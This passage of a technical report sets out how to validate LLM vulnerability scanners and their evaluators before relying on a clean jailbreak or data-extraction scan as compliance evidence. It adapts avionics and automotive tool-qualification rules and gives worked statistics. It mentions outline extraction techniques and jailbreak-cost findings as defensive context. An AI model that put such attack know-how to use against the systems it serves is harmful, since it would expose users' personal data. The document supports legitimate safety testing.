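The averages also give each category equal weight, although some had far fewer replies than others. They leave out the three categories in which the evaluators nearly always agreed, so the average for the whole scanner was probably somewhat higher than 72%. garak has since moved from version 0.13.2 to 0.18.0, and its developers may have changed any of these evaluators.

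### Evidence from outside Fujitsu

Both studies come from Fujitsu teams that included Hofman and Vainshtein. The 2026 study therefore isn't an independent confirmation of the 2024 one, though this overlap doesn't make the results wrong.

In a separate test for *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers at the Technical University of Munich and the Canadian institute Mila attacked four open models and compared four model-based safety evaluators with 6,642 human labels. The researchers assigned 2,370 of the labels, and the rest came from paid labellers who had passed a short quiz. On average, the evaluators did only slightly better than chance.

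The title overstates the problem for an ordinary scan. To save effort, the researchers had people label only replies that another evaluator, StrongREJECT, had already marked as harmful. For the main comparison, they then balanced the set so that half the replies were truly harmful. An evaluator that always agreed with StrongREJECT would score exactly 50% on this set, even if it handled the plain refusals that make up most of a scan well. The design also can't reveal harmful replies that StrongREJECT missed.

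The study is more convincing on how errors vary. When the researchers sent unmodified harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, an evaluator from the HarmBench benchmark judged 45% of the replies correctly, compared with 58% for a larger Gemma model. Correcting for false positives also changed which attack looked strongest. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported ASR had the lowest after correction.

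Such variation can make two equally safe systems look different. Chouldechova and colleagues, a group at Microsoft, which makes PyRIT, give an example with invented numbers. Attacks succeed half the time on both systems, and the evaluator is 80% accurate on both. The remaining columns follow from their figures:

| | True rate | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
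| System A | 50% | 80% | 76% | 84% | 46% |
| System B | 50% | 80% | 90% | 70% | 60% |

A buyer would probably choose System A, although the 14-point difference comes entirely from the evaluator. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a real case in which a rule-based evaluator and GPT-4 both often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful reply. This rarely happened with other models.

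Neither group tested garak's built-in evaluators, so their work doesn't confirm the figures for Misleading or MalwareGen. But it does support the more general conclusion that an evaluator's error rate on one system may not hold for another. If the recruitment company changes the model behind its assistant and the ASR falls from 6% to 4%, the assistant may have become safer, or the evaluator may misjudge its new style of reply more often.

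### garak's published detector scores

garak publishes quality scores for some of its detectors, as it calls its evaluators. The reference labels come partly from people and partly from language models. Not every detector has a score, so a company must first check whether the one it relies on does.

garak sorts the detectors into tiers by their F1 scores. A detector with an F1 above 0.8 is "Excellent", and one above 0.6 is "Good". These labels can mislead someone who relies on clean results. If every finding is genuine but the detector misses 30% of successful attacks, its F1 is 0.82, which is "Excellent". The bank's evaluator from the earlier example missed 30% of leaks and produced nine false findings as well, and its F1 of 0.65 would make it "Good". The company should ignore the tier and look up the sensitivity, which the metrics file lists as `hit_recall`.

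The garak documentation suggests that a low score may not indicate a fault in a detector that searches for fixed text, because the detector does what its design specifies. That is fair to the programmer but doesn't help the user, because the design leaves out ways an attack can succeed. In avionics terms, such a detector could pass verification against its written requirements and still fail validation because those requirements are incomplete.

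The scores also affect garak's confidence intervals. Garak accounts for a detector's sensitivity and specificity when they are available, and otherwise assumes the detector is perfect. An interval may therefore be narrow only because nobody has measured the detector's errors.

### Evaluator errors and their signs

The studies and garak's documentation suggest these entries for the company's list:

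| What goes wrong | Effect on the report | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| A rule requires exact wording | Misses when the reply differs slightly | Passed replies that nearly match the pattern |
| The evaluator looks for a refusal, but the claim is about disclosure | False findings for harmless replies, and misses when an apology precedes a leak | Findings without personal data, and long passed replies that begin with an apology |
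| A model-based evaluator misapplies its instructions | Usually a miss or false finding of one recurring type | A written explanation that contradicts the label |
| The cut-off is too high | Borderline successes pass | Many scores just below the cut-off |
| The definition of success is unclear | The ASR depends on who labels the replies | Two people disagree about the same replies |
| The evaluator uses a different definition from the claim | The ASR may be almost the reverse of the truth | Another evaluator disagrees on most replies |
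| The evaluator handles this system's style badly | The ASR changes although the system is no safer or less safe | Different error rates before and after a model change |
| Misses and false positives cancel out | The ASR looks right, but the list of failures is wrong | Two evaluators report similar ASRs but disagree on many replies |

Most of these signs are visible only in replies that passed, so someone has to read part of the full log. Using the signs to choose which replies to read is more targeted than sampling at random. For the recruitment assistant, a reviewer could start with passed replies that contain a long string of digits, an "@" or another applicant's name, then read those that continue for several sentences after an apology, and finally those where a second evaluator disagrees with the pass.

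## Deciding how much qualification a scanner needs

How much testing a scanner needs should depend on how people use its output, as it does for tools in aviation and the car industry. If a scanner's faulty evaluator misses a leak, a developer who scans a chatbot every night overlooks one bug, but a company that files one clean scan as proof of compliance may sign a false declaration.

The four tiers described here are a proposal that combines the avionics criteria with the automotive ratings, and no regulator or standards body has adopted them. LDRA's *Test tool qualification for functional safety* quotes a passage that allows other domains, such as space and electronic hardware, to use DO-330, and concludes that neither DO-330 nor the ISO 26262 process is specific to its own industry. LDRA sells qualification kits for both, so it benefits from this reading. *Fifty Years of Specification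 Completeness* (2026), which applies DO-330's rules on requalification to AI governance documents, is more cautious and calls the comparison "a structural analogy, not a regulatory transplant", which is also true of the tiers.

### Five questions

A company should answer these questions for each use of the scanner:

1. **Does a compliance claim rest on the scanner's output?** If not, the scanner needs no qualification.
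2. **Does someone independently check all of that output?** If so, it needs no qualification.
3. **Does a clean result replace other testing, or is it the only evidence?** If so, the scanner needs full validation.
4. **Does the output change the product?** If so, the company also needs evidence of how the vendor developed the scanner, and has to retest the product by other means.
5. **How bad would a missed failure be?** The answer determines how strict the tests should be.

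If a claim rests on the output but the answers to questions 2, 3 and 4 are all no, sampled validation is enough.

A compliance claim can depend on a scanner's output indirectly. If a scanner writes filter rules for a bank's chatbot and the bank claims that the chatbot protects customer data, that claim depends on the scanner even if the compliance file contains no scan report.

To check all the output, someone has to read the passes as well as the findings, without seeing the evaluator's labels. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) cites research showing that experts and novices alike rely too much on automated results, and that training alone doesn't prevent this. In another study it cites, people accepted more of an AI's recommendations when the AI explained them, whether or not the recommendations were correct. A reviewer who scrolls through 600 replies labelled "pass", each with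 a plausible explanation from an LLM judge, will probably accept some incorrect labels.

Severity comes last because it doesn't change the tier. It influences how low the miss rate must be, how many replies people should label, and whether those people should come from outside the project. The ASIL has a similar role in ISO 26262. Severity also depends on where the company uses the system. A leaked home address is a nuisance for most customers of a shoe shop, but it could be fatal for someone hiding from a violent former partner.

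### The four tiers

Each tier adds to the requirements of the one before it.

| Tier | When it applies | What the company needs | Avionics | ISO 26262 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0: No qualification** | The use is exploratory, or someone fully checks the output | Nothing | No qualification, so no criterion | TI1 if exploratory, or TI2 and TD1 if fully checked; TCL1 |
| **1: Sampled validation** | The scan supports a claim alongside other tests that are likely to catch its misses | A comparison of the evaluator's labels with people's labels on a sample of replies | Criterion 3 | TI2, TD2, TCL2 |
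| **2: Full validation** | A clean result is the only evidence, or justifies less human testing | A measured miss rate for each attack category in the claim | Criterion 2 | TI2, TD3, TCL3 |
| **3: Development evidence and retesting** | The scanner's output enters the product | Records of how the vendor built and tested the scanner, and a retest of the product by other means | Criterion 1 | TI2, TD3, TCL3 |

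If other tests would almost certainly catch what the scanner misses, ISO 26262 requires no qualification, but avionics standards do. The proposal follows the avionics standards here and puts the scanner in Tier 1, because few companies could prove that their other tests catch nearly every kind of leak.

The proposal is stricter than avionics when a clean scan is the only evidence. Read literally, criterion 2 applies only if the company uses the tool to justify cutting something else, so it doesn't cover a company that never planned any other tests. This gap is tolerable in avionics because DO-178C requires several kinds of check. The recruitment company has no such list of required tests, so without Tier 2's wider wording it could lower its tier by never planning any human testing.

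Under ISO 26262, Tiers 2 and 3 have the same ratings, so the extra requirements in Tier 3 come from avionics.

DO-178C also suggests how good a scanner should be. According to a passage quoted by LDRA, a qualified tool should provide "confidence at least equivalent to that of the processes" it eliminates, reduces or automates. A Tier 2 scanner should therefore recognise leaks about as reliably as the human testers it replaces, but it doesn't have to be perfect, since they also miss things.

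### Four uses of a scanner

| Use | Does a claim rest on it? | Does someone check all the output? | Does it replace other testing? | Does it change the product? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly developer scan | No | No | No | No | 0 |
| Release gate, with other tests before each release | Yes | No | No | No | 1 |
| The recruitment provider's clean scan, in place of human red teaming | Yes | No | Yes | No | 2 |
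| Scanner that generates guardrails | Yes, through the guardrails | No | Possibly | Yes | 3 |

**The nightly scan** stays in Tier 0 only as long as nobody cites its passes. After a year, the developers will have hundreds of clean reports, and a compliance officer may be tempted to attach them to the technical file. The scanner would then need qualification, even though it hadn't changed. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a tool that searches software for errors, describes the same choice for aircraft projects, where developers can either qualify the tool or treat it as an aid whose output needs independent checking.

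**A release gate** automatically blocks a new version if its ASR is above a limit. Promptfoo lists automated checks in CI/CD, the pipeline that builds and tests each version, as one use of its tool. The gate controls whether a version ships but doesn't change the version itself, so criterion 1 doesn't apply.

The Tier 1 rating assumes that the company also tests its access controls and has people attack the assistant before each release. A quarterly security test isn't a good substitute because, even if it finds a leak that the gate missed, the assistant could already have been disclosing applicants' phone numbers for two months. If the quarterly test is the only other test, the gate belongs in Tier 2.

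The gate also moves to Tier 2 if the developers use its clean results to justify leaving out an access control, because Criterion 2 covers cuts to development work as well as to testing.

**The recruitment provider** planned to have people attack its assistant but cancelled the exercise because the scan was clean. Similarly, the manager proposed dropping the robustness tests after the static analyser's clean report. The provider now needs to know the scanner's miss rate for each kind of extraction attack in its claim.

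### Moving the recruitment case down a tier

The company can move to Tier 1 by restoring some human testing. Suppose the scanner made 600 attempts and reported no leaks. Two testers then make a total of 60 attempts through the applicant chat. They don't use the scanner's prompts, and they judge the replies themselves, using the test plan's definition of disclosure. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of causing a leak, the testers have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At five minutes per attempt, this takes five hours.

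| | Clean scan alone | Clean scan with the human sample |
|---|---|---|
| Does it replace human testing? | Yes | No |
| Avionics criterion | 2 | 3 |
| ISO 26262 | TI2, TD3, TCL3 | TI2, TD2, TCL2 |
| Tier | 2 | 1 |

TD2 is easier for the company to defend than TD1, even with the 95% figure, because the two testers may think of similar attacks and may not try the one kind whose leaks the evaluator misses.

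A strict avionics engineer would object that criterion 2 also covers a *reduction* in testing, and that 60 attempts may be far fewer than the company originally planned. The objection is fair if the company chose 60 because the scan was clean. To answer it, the company should set the size of the human test before the scan, at a number it would consider sufficient whatever the scan found.

In Tier 1, the company still has to validate the evaluator on a sample. If the evaluator missed leaks in 30 or more of the 600 replies, the true success rate is at least 5% and the claim is false. A random sample of 60 replies, which takes about half an hour to read, would then have a 96% chance of containing at least one of those leaks.

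If the readers find a missed leak, the company should return to full validation, because the evaluator makes the kind of error that matters most. A leak that the testers find through their own attempts is harder to interpret, since the scanner may never have tried that attack. The testers can pass the reply to the evaluator, and if it returns 0, the evaluator would have missed the leak even if the scanner had tried the attack.

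### Why a second scanner doesn't lower the tier

Running another scanner is cheaper than paying testers, and ISO 26262 accepts a separately developed tool as a form of error detection. Avionics is stricter. In *Dissimilar tools*, Pothon (2015) argues that an unqualified tool earns no credit, so several together earn none either ("n x 0 = 0 for any n"). He thinks that two sufficiently different tools could each be qualified at TQL-5 instead of one at TQL-4. This is his own view, published after an industry working group failed to agree on the subject. He also mentions that projects have sometimes used two unqualified tools for simple jobs such as comparing files.

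Pothon counts two tools as different only if they share no code components. Even two tools written in the same programming language might not qualify, because they may depend on the same compiler or libraries. LLM judges from different companies may make the same mistakes even though they share no obvious component. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) used a panel of leading models to grade the actions of AI agents and found that the models all tended to miss escalation chains, in which an attack gets worse from one step to the next.

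Erez and colleagues also tested whether several judges would do better than one. A majority vote of three models was right on 88.1% of garak replies, while the best of the three alone was right on 89.3%. Voting can help when the judges make different mistakes, but here the two weaker judges sometimes outvoted the strongest.

Under the proposal, a second scanner therefore lowers the tier only if the company has validated at least one of the two evaluators and has evidence that the two don't miss the same leaks. It can get that evidence from replies that people have labelled, but labelling them is much of the work it hoped to avoid by adding a second scanner.

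### Scanners that generate guardrails

A guardrail is a filter that checks messages to or from a model and blocks the ones that break its rules. Several products now write these rules from scan results:

| Product | What it does with the findings | How the rules reach the application |
|---|---|---|
| Fujitsu's scanner and guardrail | Generates check rules for the vulnerabilities it detects | Automatically |
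| Promptfoo's adaptive guardrails | Generates policies from successful attacks | A user generates, tests and saves them |
| SPLX's Policy Generator | Drafts a policy for the chosen guardrail provider | A user applies or exports the policy |
| Palo Alto Networks' AI Red Teaming | Recommends guardrail settings | A user creates and attaches the settings manually |

The descriptions come from Fujitsu's *LLM Vulnerability Scanner and Guardrails*, Promptfoo's *Adaptive Guardrails*, SPLX's *Introducing Policy Generator* (2025) and Palo Alto Networks' *Remediation Recommendations for AI Red Teaming Risk Assessment*. Developers can also build the step into their own software. Enkrypt AI's *Generate a guardrail and policy for risk mitigation based on summary* documents an interface that takes a scan summary and returns a guardrail configuration.

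A false finding wastes a few minutes if the output is a report, but it can break the product if the output is a rule. In the bank example, the evaluator wrongly reported a leak when the chatbot refused to disclose an address and offered to help the customer update their own. A rule based on that finding might block customers who want to update their address. In Tier 3, the company therefore needs to measure specificity as well as sensitivity.

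A few false findings can affect many rules. Promptfoo puts five sampled examples into the prompt that generates a policy. Nine of the bank's 23 findings were false, so a random sample of five would have a 94% chance of including at least one false finding. Promptfoo advises users to look for overly broad rules if their guardrail blocks legitimate requests.

Misses can instead make a repeat scan look clean while some attacks still succeed. The bank's scanner made 200 attempts, of which 20 succeeded, and the evaluator caught 14. Suppose the new rules block those 14 attacks and all the false findings, but nothing else. The bank repeats the scan with the same prompts and gets the same replies to everything the rules let through. The evaluator again misses the other six leaks, so the ASR is now 0%, while the true success rate is 3%. The guardrail has made the chatbot safer, but the clean result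 is false because the bank used the same evaluator to choose the rules and to test them.

The retest therefore needs attacks from another source, and people or a different, validated evaluator should judge the replies. It should also include ordinary requests, to find out what the guardrail wrongly blocks. For the recruitment assistant, these could include questions in several languages from applicants about their own data, because a rule that mainly blocks applicants who write in Polish would create a new compliance problem.

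Pothon explains that a code generator that crashes normally produces no file, so nobody can build the aircraft software and the fault does no harm in flight. But if a guardrail generator crashes, the chatbot keeps running without the new rule. The company therefore needs to check that every intended rule is active, as well as that the existing rules work.

Avionics rules would let the company choose between qualifying the generator and fully verifying its output. Tier 3 requires some of both because neither is likely to be complete. The company can't verify a rule against every message that users might send. The strictest avionics requirements also include testing the decisions in a tool's source code. The company can't meet them if a language model writes the rules, because most of that model's behaviour isn't in source code.

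The development evidence should at least identify the model that writes the rules and its instructions, describe how the vendor tested them, and list the known problems. The company may have to negotiate for these records, and it cannot complete Tier 3 if the vendor refuses to provide them.

A scanner can move out of Tier 3 if a competent person compares each proposed rule with a written requirement, tests whether it blocks what it should and allows what it should, and only then installs it. The rules are then no longer unverified output, and the scanner's tier depends on what the company does with its clean results. Palo Alto Networks' manual step and Promptfoo's test page both allow this check, but a user can also approve a rule without thinking about it. SPLX advertises policies "in just a few clicks", which doesn't leave enough time to verify them. Fujitsu promotes its system as a way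 for non-experts to operate generative AI securely, but a non-expert may not recognise a bad rule.

### Objections to borrowing from aircraft and cars

Aircraft software developers can check their code against detailed written requirements, but nobody can write a complete specification of what a chatbot should say. A method that depends on written requirements may therefore seem pointless for chatbots.

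But the company has to specify only the scanner's task, not the chatbot's whole behaviour. People can test a requirement such as "The evaluator returns 1 whenever a reply contains another applicant's phone number, in digits or in words", even if they can't predict what the chatbot will say. Such requirements work well for leaked data and other failures that people can recognise reliably.

The reply is much weaker for vague categories such as garak's Topic, which covers controversial subjects. If people can't agree on what counts as a success, the company can't measure a miss rate and shouldn't use a clean result in that category as its only evidence. The company also has no complete list of possible attacks to check its probes against, so this part of the objection remains.

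Another difference is that a person who wants the applicants' data might deliberately look for weaknesses in the software, whereas an airspeed sensor fails by accident. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, measured what it would cost an attacker to make four leading models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be made to do so for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests.

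Adaptive attacks don't invalidate the recruitment company's narrow claim, because it covers only the listed probes on one build of the assistant. But they can make the evaluator's qualification out of date. If attackers start asking the assistant to spell phone numbers backwards, the evaluator's old miss rate is weak evidence of whether it will recognise those replies. The objection does hold for the broader claim that the assistant is robust against data extraction. Neither avionics standards nor ISO 26262 has a tool criterion for an opponent who changes tactics, and qualifying the scanner can't make up for the lack of one.

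The lack of an accepted severity scale is a more practical problem. Jailbreaks have no equivalent of aviation's levels A to D. According to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, "there is no agreed-upon framework" for describing their severity. Several groups have proposed one:

- Anthropic published a draft. Quartz (2026) reported that it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a version for the whole industry. This would score how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's capabilities, how widely it does so, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon, and how easily others could discover it.
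- The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, proposed a rating system in November 2026 that resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) for software flaws, as reported by Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.
- Microsoft has its own severity classes for vulnerabilities in its AI systems.
- *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* grades the worst action an AI agent took, from L0, where the agent does nothing harmful, to L6, where for example it sends content to an outside address and then deletes the record. In its tests, one defence had an ASR of zero but still let through an action outside the agent's permitted scope.

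Existing software scores don't solve the problem. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) applied CVSS version 3.1 to LLM systems and found no direct way to represent some failures, such as floods of prompts that run up costs. Its substitutes gave similar scores to quite different attacks.

The new scales may not suit compliance claims either. A scale based on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's capabilities would probably score the leak of one applicant's phone number very low, because the attacker learns nothing dangerous. But that leak is the failure that matters for the applicant and for the claim about personal data.

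The tiers can work without a common scale because they depend on how the company uses the output. The company can describe the worst plausible result of a miss in a sentence, such as "An applicant's current employer learns that they are looking for another job", and use it to justify its limit for the miss rate. But another company could describe the same leak as trivial and label a tenth as many replies. In aviation, FAA engineers check the level a company proposes, but a recruitment provider that assesses its own product has nobody to check its choice.

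## Testing a scanner before relying on it

The recruitment company cancelled its human testing because the scan was clean, so it has to find out how often its evaluator misses a leak. The work has seven steps:

1. Write down what the scanner must do for each attack category.
2. Freeze the configuration.
3. Run the scanner against targets that behave in a known way.
4. Collect replies like those of the real system.
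5. Have two people label the replies, and measure how well they agree.
6. Calculate the evaluator's sensitivity and specificity from their labels.
7. Accept or reject the scanner for each category.

No standard prescribes this procedure for LLM scanners. The procedure adapts the avionics approach at TQL-5. A scanner in Tier 1 can be tested with a smaller labelled sample.

### Requirements for each attack category

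A good requirement lets two people work out the right label without consulting each other. The company could write these for three kinds of extraction:

| Category | The evaluator returns 1 if the reply | The evaluator returns 0 if the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Contact details | Gives another applicant's phone number, email or home address, in digits or in words | Gives only the details of the person asking |
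| Application status | Confirms that another named person applied | Confirms only that the vacancy exists |
| Interview notes | Quotes or paraphrases notes about another applicant | Gives general advice about interviews |

The company also has to decide how to treat invented data, because a language model can make up a plausible phone number for a real applicant. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* judged whether the model was trying to comply, so they could count malicious code as harmful even if it wouldn't run. By that rule, an invented number counts as a successful attack. But the company's claim is about disclosing another applicant's data, which an invented number doesn't do, so it should probably score 0. The company's labellers will then need access to the database to tell real numbers from invented ones.

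The harness must also meet requirements. For example, the report must count every attempt that ended without a scored reply, and a run is incomplete if fewer than 95% of its planned attempts were scored.

The same document should include the limits on the evaluator's errors, because a company that chooses them after seeing the results will usually choose limits its evaluator already meets.

### Freezing the configuration

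The company records every setting that could change a label: the scanner's version, the probes, the number of replies per prompt, the evaluator and its cut-off, the length limit, the response field the scanner reads, and the build of the assistant. For a model-based evaluator, it also records the exact model and its instructions.

Erez and colleagues capped replies at 512 tokens and set the temperature, which controls how much a model's replies vary, to 0. This suited their study because they wanted to isolate the effect of the evaluator. The recruitment company should instead use the temperature its customers get, since a leak that appears in one reply in 50 may never appear at temperature 0.

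If someone changes a setting after this step, the company has to repeat the tests that the setting could affect. Lowering the cut-off to catch a leak the evaluator missed may be sensible, but the old replies are not a fair test of the new cut-off.

### Targets that behave in a known way

Before testing how accurately the evaluator labels replies, the company checks that replies reach the evaluator and that the scanner counts the labels correctly. It can do this by replacing the assistant with small programs that return prepared replies.

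| Target | Expected result | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Always fails: gives an invented applicant's phone number | ASR of 100% | The evaluator is not reading the reply |
| Always refuses | ASR of 0% | The evaluator mistakes refusals for leaks |
| Returns errors, some as failed connections and some as chat messages | No scored attempts, and an incomplete run | The scanner counts errors as passes |
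| Leaks in every twentieth reply | ASR of 5% | The scanner loses replies or miscounts them |
| Leaks only at the end of a long reply | ASR of 100% | A length limit cuts off the leak |
| Repeats the prompt | ASR of 0% | The evaluator mistakes the attack's own words for a leak |

garak includes several such targets. One always returns an empty string, one returns no output at all, one repeats the last message and one returns a fixed string. It also has detectors that always give the same verdict, for testing the rest of the program.

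garak's *Basic test* combines the empty-string target with a detector that always passes, and the score is 10/10. This confirms that the core code runs. It also demonstrates that a target can say nothing at all and get a perfect score, which is why the company needs the target that always fails.

These programs can't measure sensitivity. If the scanner catches the same prepared leak 600 times, the company has tested one leak.

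### What seeded vulnerabilities can show

A seeded vulnerability is a weakness that the company plants in a copy of its own system. The recruitment company could add ten invented applicants, each with a unique phone number, to a test database and switch off the access control that stops the chat from reading other people's records. It then runs the full scan. A text search of the log will find every reply that printed one of the planted numbers in digits, however the evaluator labelled the reply.

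If the scanner reports these leaks, its probes, harness and evaluator can together find this weakness. If it doesn't, the log helps to locate the fault. If a reply contains a planted number but is labelled 0, the evaluator missed the leak. If the log contains no planted numbers, either the probes never triggered the leak or the harness failed to record it.

Seeding can't show what share of unknown weaknesses the scanner would find, because people plant the weaknesses they can think of, and the scanner's developers may well have thought of the same ones. Even if ten planted weaknesses were typical of all weaknesses, finding all ten would only show, at 95% confidence, that the scanner finds more than 74% of all weaknesses.

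Planted leaks may also be easier to recognise than real ones. Both the evaluator and the text search would probably miss a hint such as "her number ends in 482, and the rest matches the office line". But a weakened copy of the assistant makes it easy to collect the many truly successful attacks that the next step needs.

### Building the labelled set

The labelled replies should come from the company's own assistant when it faces the same kinds of attack used in the scan, because an evaluator's error rates vary between systems and attacks.

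Finding enough leaks by random sampling is slow. If 3% of attempts cause a leak, a sample must contain about 2,000 replies to yield 59 leaks, and each labeller would need more than 16 hours to read them at half a minute per reply. The company can collect leaks faster from the weakened copy, or from testers who write their own attacks. It should keep the same model and instructions where possible, so that the replies have the same style.

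Labeling only the scanner's findings would be quicker still, but the set would then contain no misses. Whoever selects the replies shouldn't see the evaluator's labels.

The failed attacks should be chosen at random from an ordinary scan of the real build. A tester may want to add awkward cases, such as an applicant asking for their own phone number. These help find faults, but the company should report them separately because they would make the specificity look lower than it is in a normal scan.

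Suppose the company collects 100 leaks and 200 failed attacks in the contact details category. If two people each label all 300 replies, at half a minute per reply, the labelling takes five person-hours.

### Two labellers and their agreement

Both people label every reply without seeing each other's labels or the evaluator's. A company can also copy two precautions from *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Paid labellers first had to pass a quiz of ten examples with known labels. The researchers later reviewed 90 of the assignments and agreed on whether the reply was harmful in 95% of them.

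Percentage agreement can mislead when leaks are rare. Suppose two people label 200 random replies, each marks ten as leaks, and only two of those are the same. They agree on 184 replies, or 92%, but they disagree about nearly every possible leak. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both people assigned labels at random but at the same overall rates. In this example $p_e$ is 0.905, so kappa is only 0.16. By contrast, the 93% agreement between GPT-5.2 and a human labeller in Erez and colleagues' study corresponds to a kappa of 0.85.

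The company should keep the original labels and have a third person settle the disagreements. Disputed replies are often the hardest to judge, so removing them would make the evaluator look better. If many replies remain in dispute, the definition needs work before any evaluator can pass or fail against it.

The original labels can also be used to estimate how often a careful human reader misses a leak. If the final set contains 100 leaks and one labeller first missed six of them, that reader's miss rate is about 6%. Under DO-178C's standard of equivalent confidence, an evaluator with a 5% miss rate would then be a reasonable replacement for that reader. The real human miss rate may be somewhat higher, because the final set omits any leak that both labellers missed.

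### How many successful attacks to label

Only truly successful attacks provide evidence about misses. If the evaluator misses 5% of them, it catches each one with probability 0.95, and it catches all of $n$ independent successes with probability $0.95^n$. The company wants this to be at most 5%, so that an evaluator with a 5% miss rate would rarely get a perfect score:

$$0.95^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} = 58.4$$

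The company needs 59 successes with no misses to be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 5%. To be equally confident that the miss rate is below 1%, it needs 299 successes with no misses.

If the company allows one miss, it has to add the probability of exactly one:

$$0.95^n + n \times 0.05 \times 0.95^{n-1} \le 0.05$$

The smallest $n$ that satisfies this is 93. The same method gives the other numbers:

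| Misses allowed | Miss rate below 10% | Miss rate below 5% | Miss rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

The smallest test often fails good evaluators. An evaluator with a true miss rate of 2% has only a 30% chance of catching all 59. Its chance of passing rises to 44% if the company labels 93 and allows one miss, and to 55% if the company labels 124 and allows two.

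The company has to choose the row before labeling begins. If it could respond to one miss in the first 59 cases by labeling 34 more and claiming the result for 93, an evaluator with a 5% miss rate would pass about 7.5% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

All these numbers hold only if the successes are independent, so 59 replies to 12 prompts are not enough. The simplest solution is to use one reply per prompt. If the company has to keep several, it can calculate its intervals by resampling whole prompts, each with all its replies. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers, did the same with papers, resampling each with all its reviews 10,000 times.

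Errors in the reference labels also limit how low a miss rate the company can demonstrate. If 2% of the labels are wrong, it can't demonstrate a miss rate below 1%, however many replies it labels.

### Accepting or rejecting each category

In 2024, Brokman and colleagues proposed that regulators set baseline requirements for scanners. If the evaluator's accuracy for a set of vulnerabilities fell below a threshold, the scanner would not qualify to detect that set, even if it had probes for it. They didn't suggest a figure for the threshold.

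Qualifying each set separately makes sense because the accuracy of garak's built-in evaluators in Erez and colleagues' study ranged from 2% in the Misleading category to 100% in AV Spam Scanning. Accuracy can be high even when the miss rate is also high, so the company should set separate limits for misses and false positives.

The limit for misses depends on how much harm a missed leak could do and how many leaks human readers miss. The limit for false positives depends on the claim the results must support. An evaluator with a specificity of 95% reports an attack success rate (ASR) of about 5% for an assistant that never leaks, so it is nearly useless for supporting a claim that the ASR is below 5%.

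garak's published detector scores can help a company choose which evaluators to test first. The metrics file lists specificity as `pass_recall`. However, the confidence intervals in the file are for F1, so a user can't read the uncertainty in the miss rate from them.

If the evaluator fails in one category, the company can replace it, have people read all the replies in that category, or remove the category from its claim. The company needs to test a replacement on new replies, because its developers will have seen which ones the first evaluator missed. A category also stays out of the claim if it has too few successful attacks to test the evaluator, even if the evaluator judged those few correctly.

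### Correcting a reported rate for evaluator errors

A company that knows its evaluator's error rates can estimate the true success rate from the reported one. Take the earlier formula for the ASR that a scanner reports on average, where $p$ is the true success rate. Collecting the terms that contain $p$ gives

$$\text{reported ASR} = p\,(\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1) + (1 - \text{specificity})$$

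and solving for $p$ gives the corrected rate:

$$p = \frac{\text{reported ASR} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published this formula for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied it to results scored by language models.

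Suppose the recruitment company's scanner reports an ASR of 4%, and the evaluator has a sensitivity of 0.60. All these inputs are invented. With a specificity of 1.00, the corrected rate is

$$\frac{0.04}{0.60} = 6.7\%$$

which is over the 5% limit. With a specificity of 0.98, it is

$$\frac{0.04 - 0.02}{0.58} = 3.4\%$$

which is under it. The result crosses the limit at a specificity of about 0.989, or one false positive in 95 failed attacks. Two hundred labelled failures can't settle the matter. Even if the evaluator labels all of them correctly, its true specificity could plausibly be as low as 0.985.

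### Adding the sampling uncertainty

The scan covers a limited number of attempts, and the company estimates sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of labels. Lee and colleagues combine the three uncertainties in one standard error:

$$\mathrm{SE}(p) = \frac{1}{Se + Sp - 1}\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{N} + p^2\,\frac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1} + (1-p)^2\,\frac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0}}$$

$r$ is the reported ASR from $N$ attempts, $Se$ is the sensitivity measured on $m_1$ successful attacks, and $Sp$ is the specificity measured on $m_0$ failed ones. The interval calculation adds a few imaginary observations to each count, including one correct and one incorrect label for both sensitivity and specificity, so 200 correct labels out of 200 aren't treated as proof of perfect accuracy.

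The table applies their interval to a scan with 24 reported successes in 600 attempts. The last row is for a better evaluator, which caught 92 of 93 labelled leaks. All three specificity estimates are based on 200 labelled failures.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported ASR | Corrected rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (60 of 100) | 1.00 | 4% | 6.7% | 3.2% to 9.8% |
| 0.60 (60 of 100) | 0.98 | 4% | 3.4% | 0% to 7.8% |
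| 0.99 (92 of 93) | 1.00 | 4% | 4.0% | 2.0% to 5.8% |

All three intervals include 5%, so the company can't claim to be below the limit. In the last row, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 600 attempts rather than from the evaluator. If the same evaluator reported 12 successes instead of 24, the interval would run from 0.3% to 3.4%, and the claim would hold.

With the weaker evaluator and a specificity of 0.98, the company would need about 5,000 attempts and 2,500 labelled failures to bring the upper end just below 5%. Replacing the evaluator would almost certainly cost less.

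For this weaker evaluator, directly minimising the standard error means labelling about eight failed attacks for every successful one. Proving a low miss rate requires the opposite balance, so the company should plan the two numbers separately.

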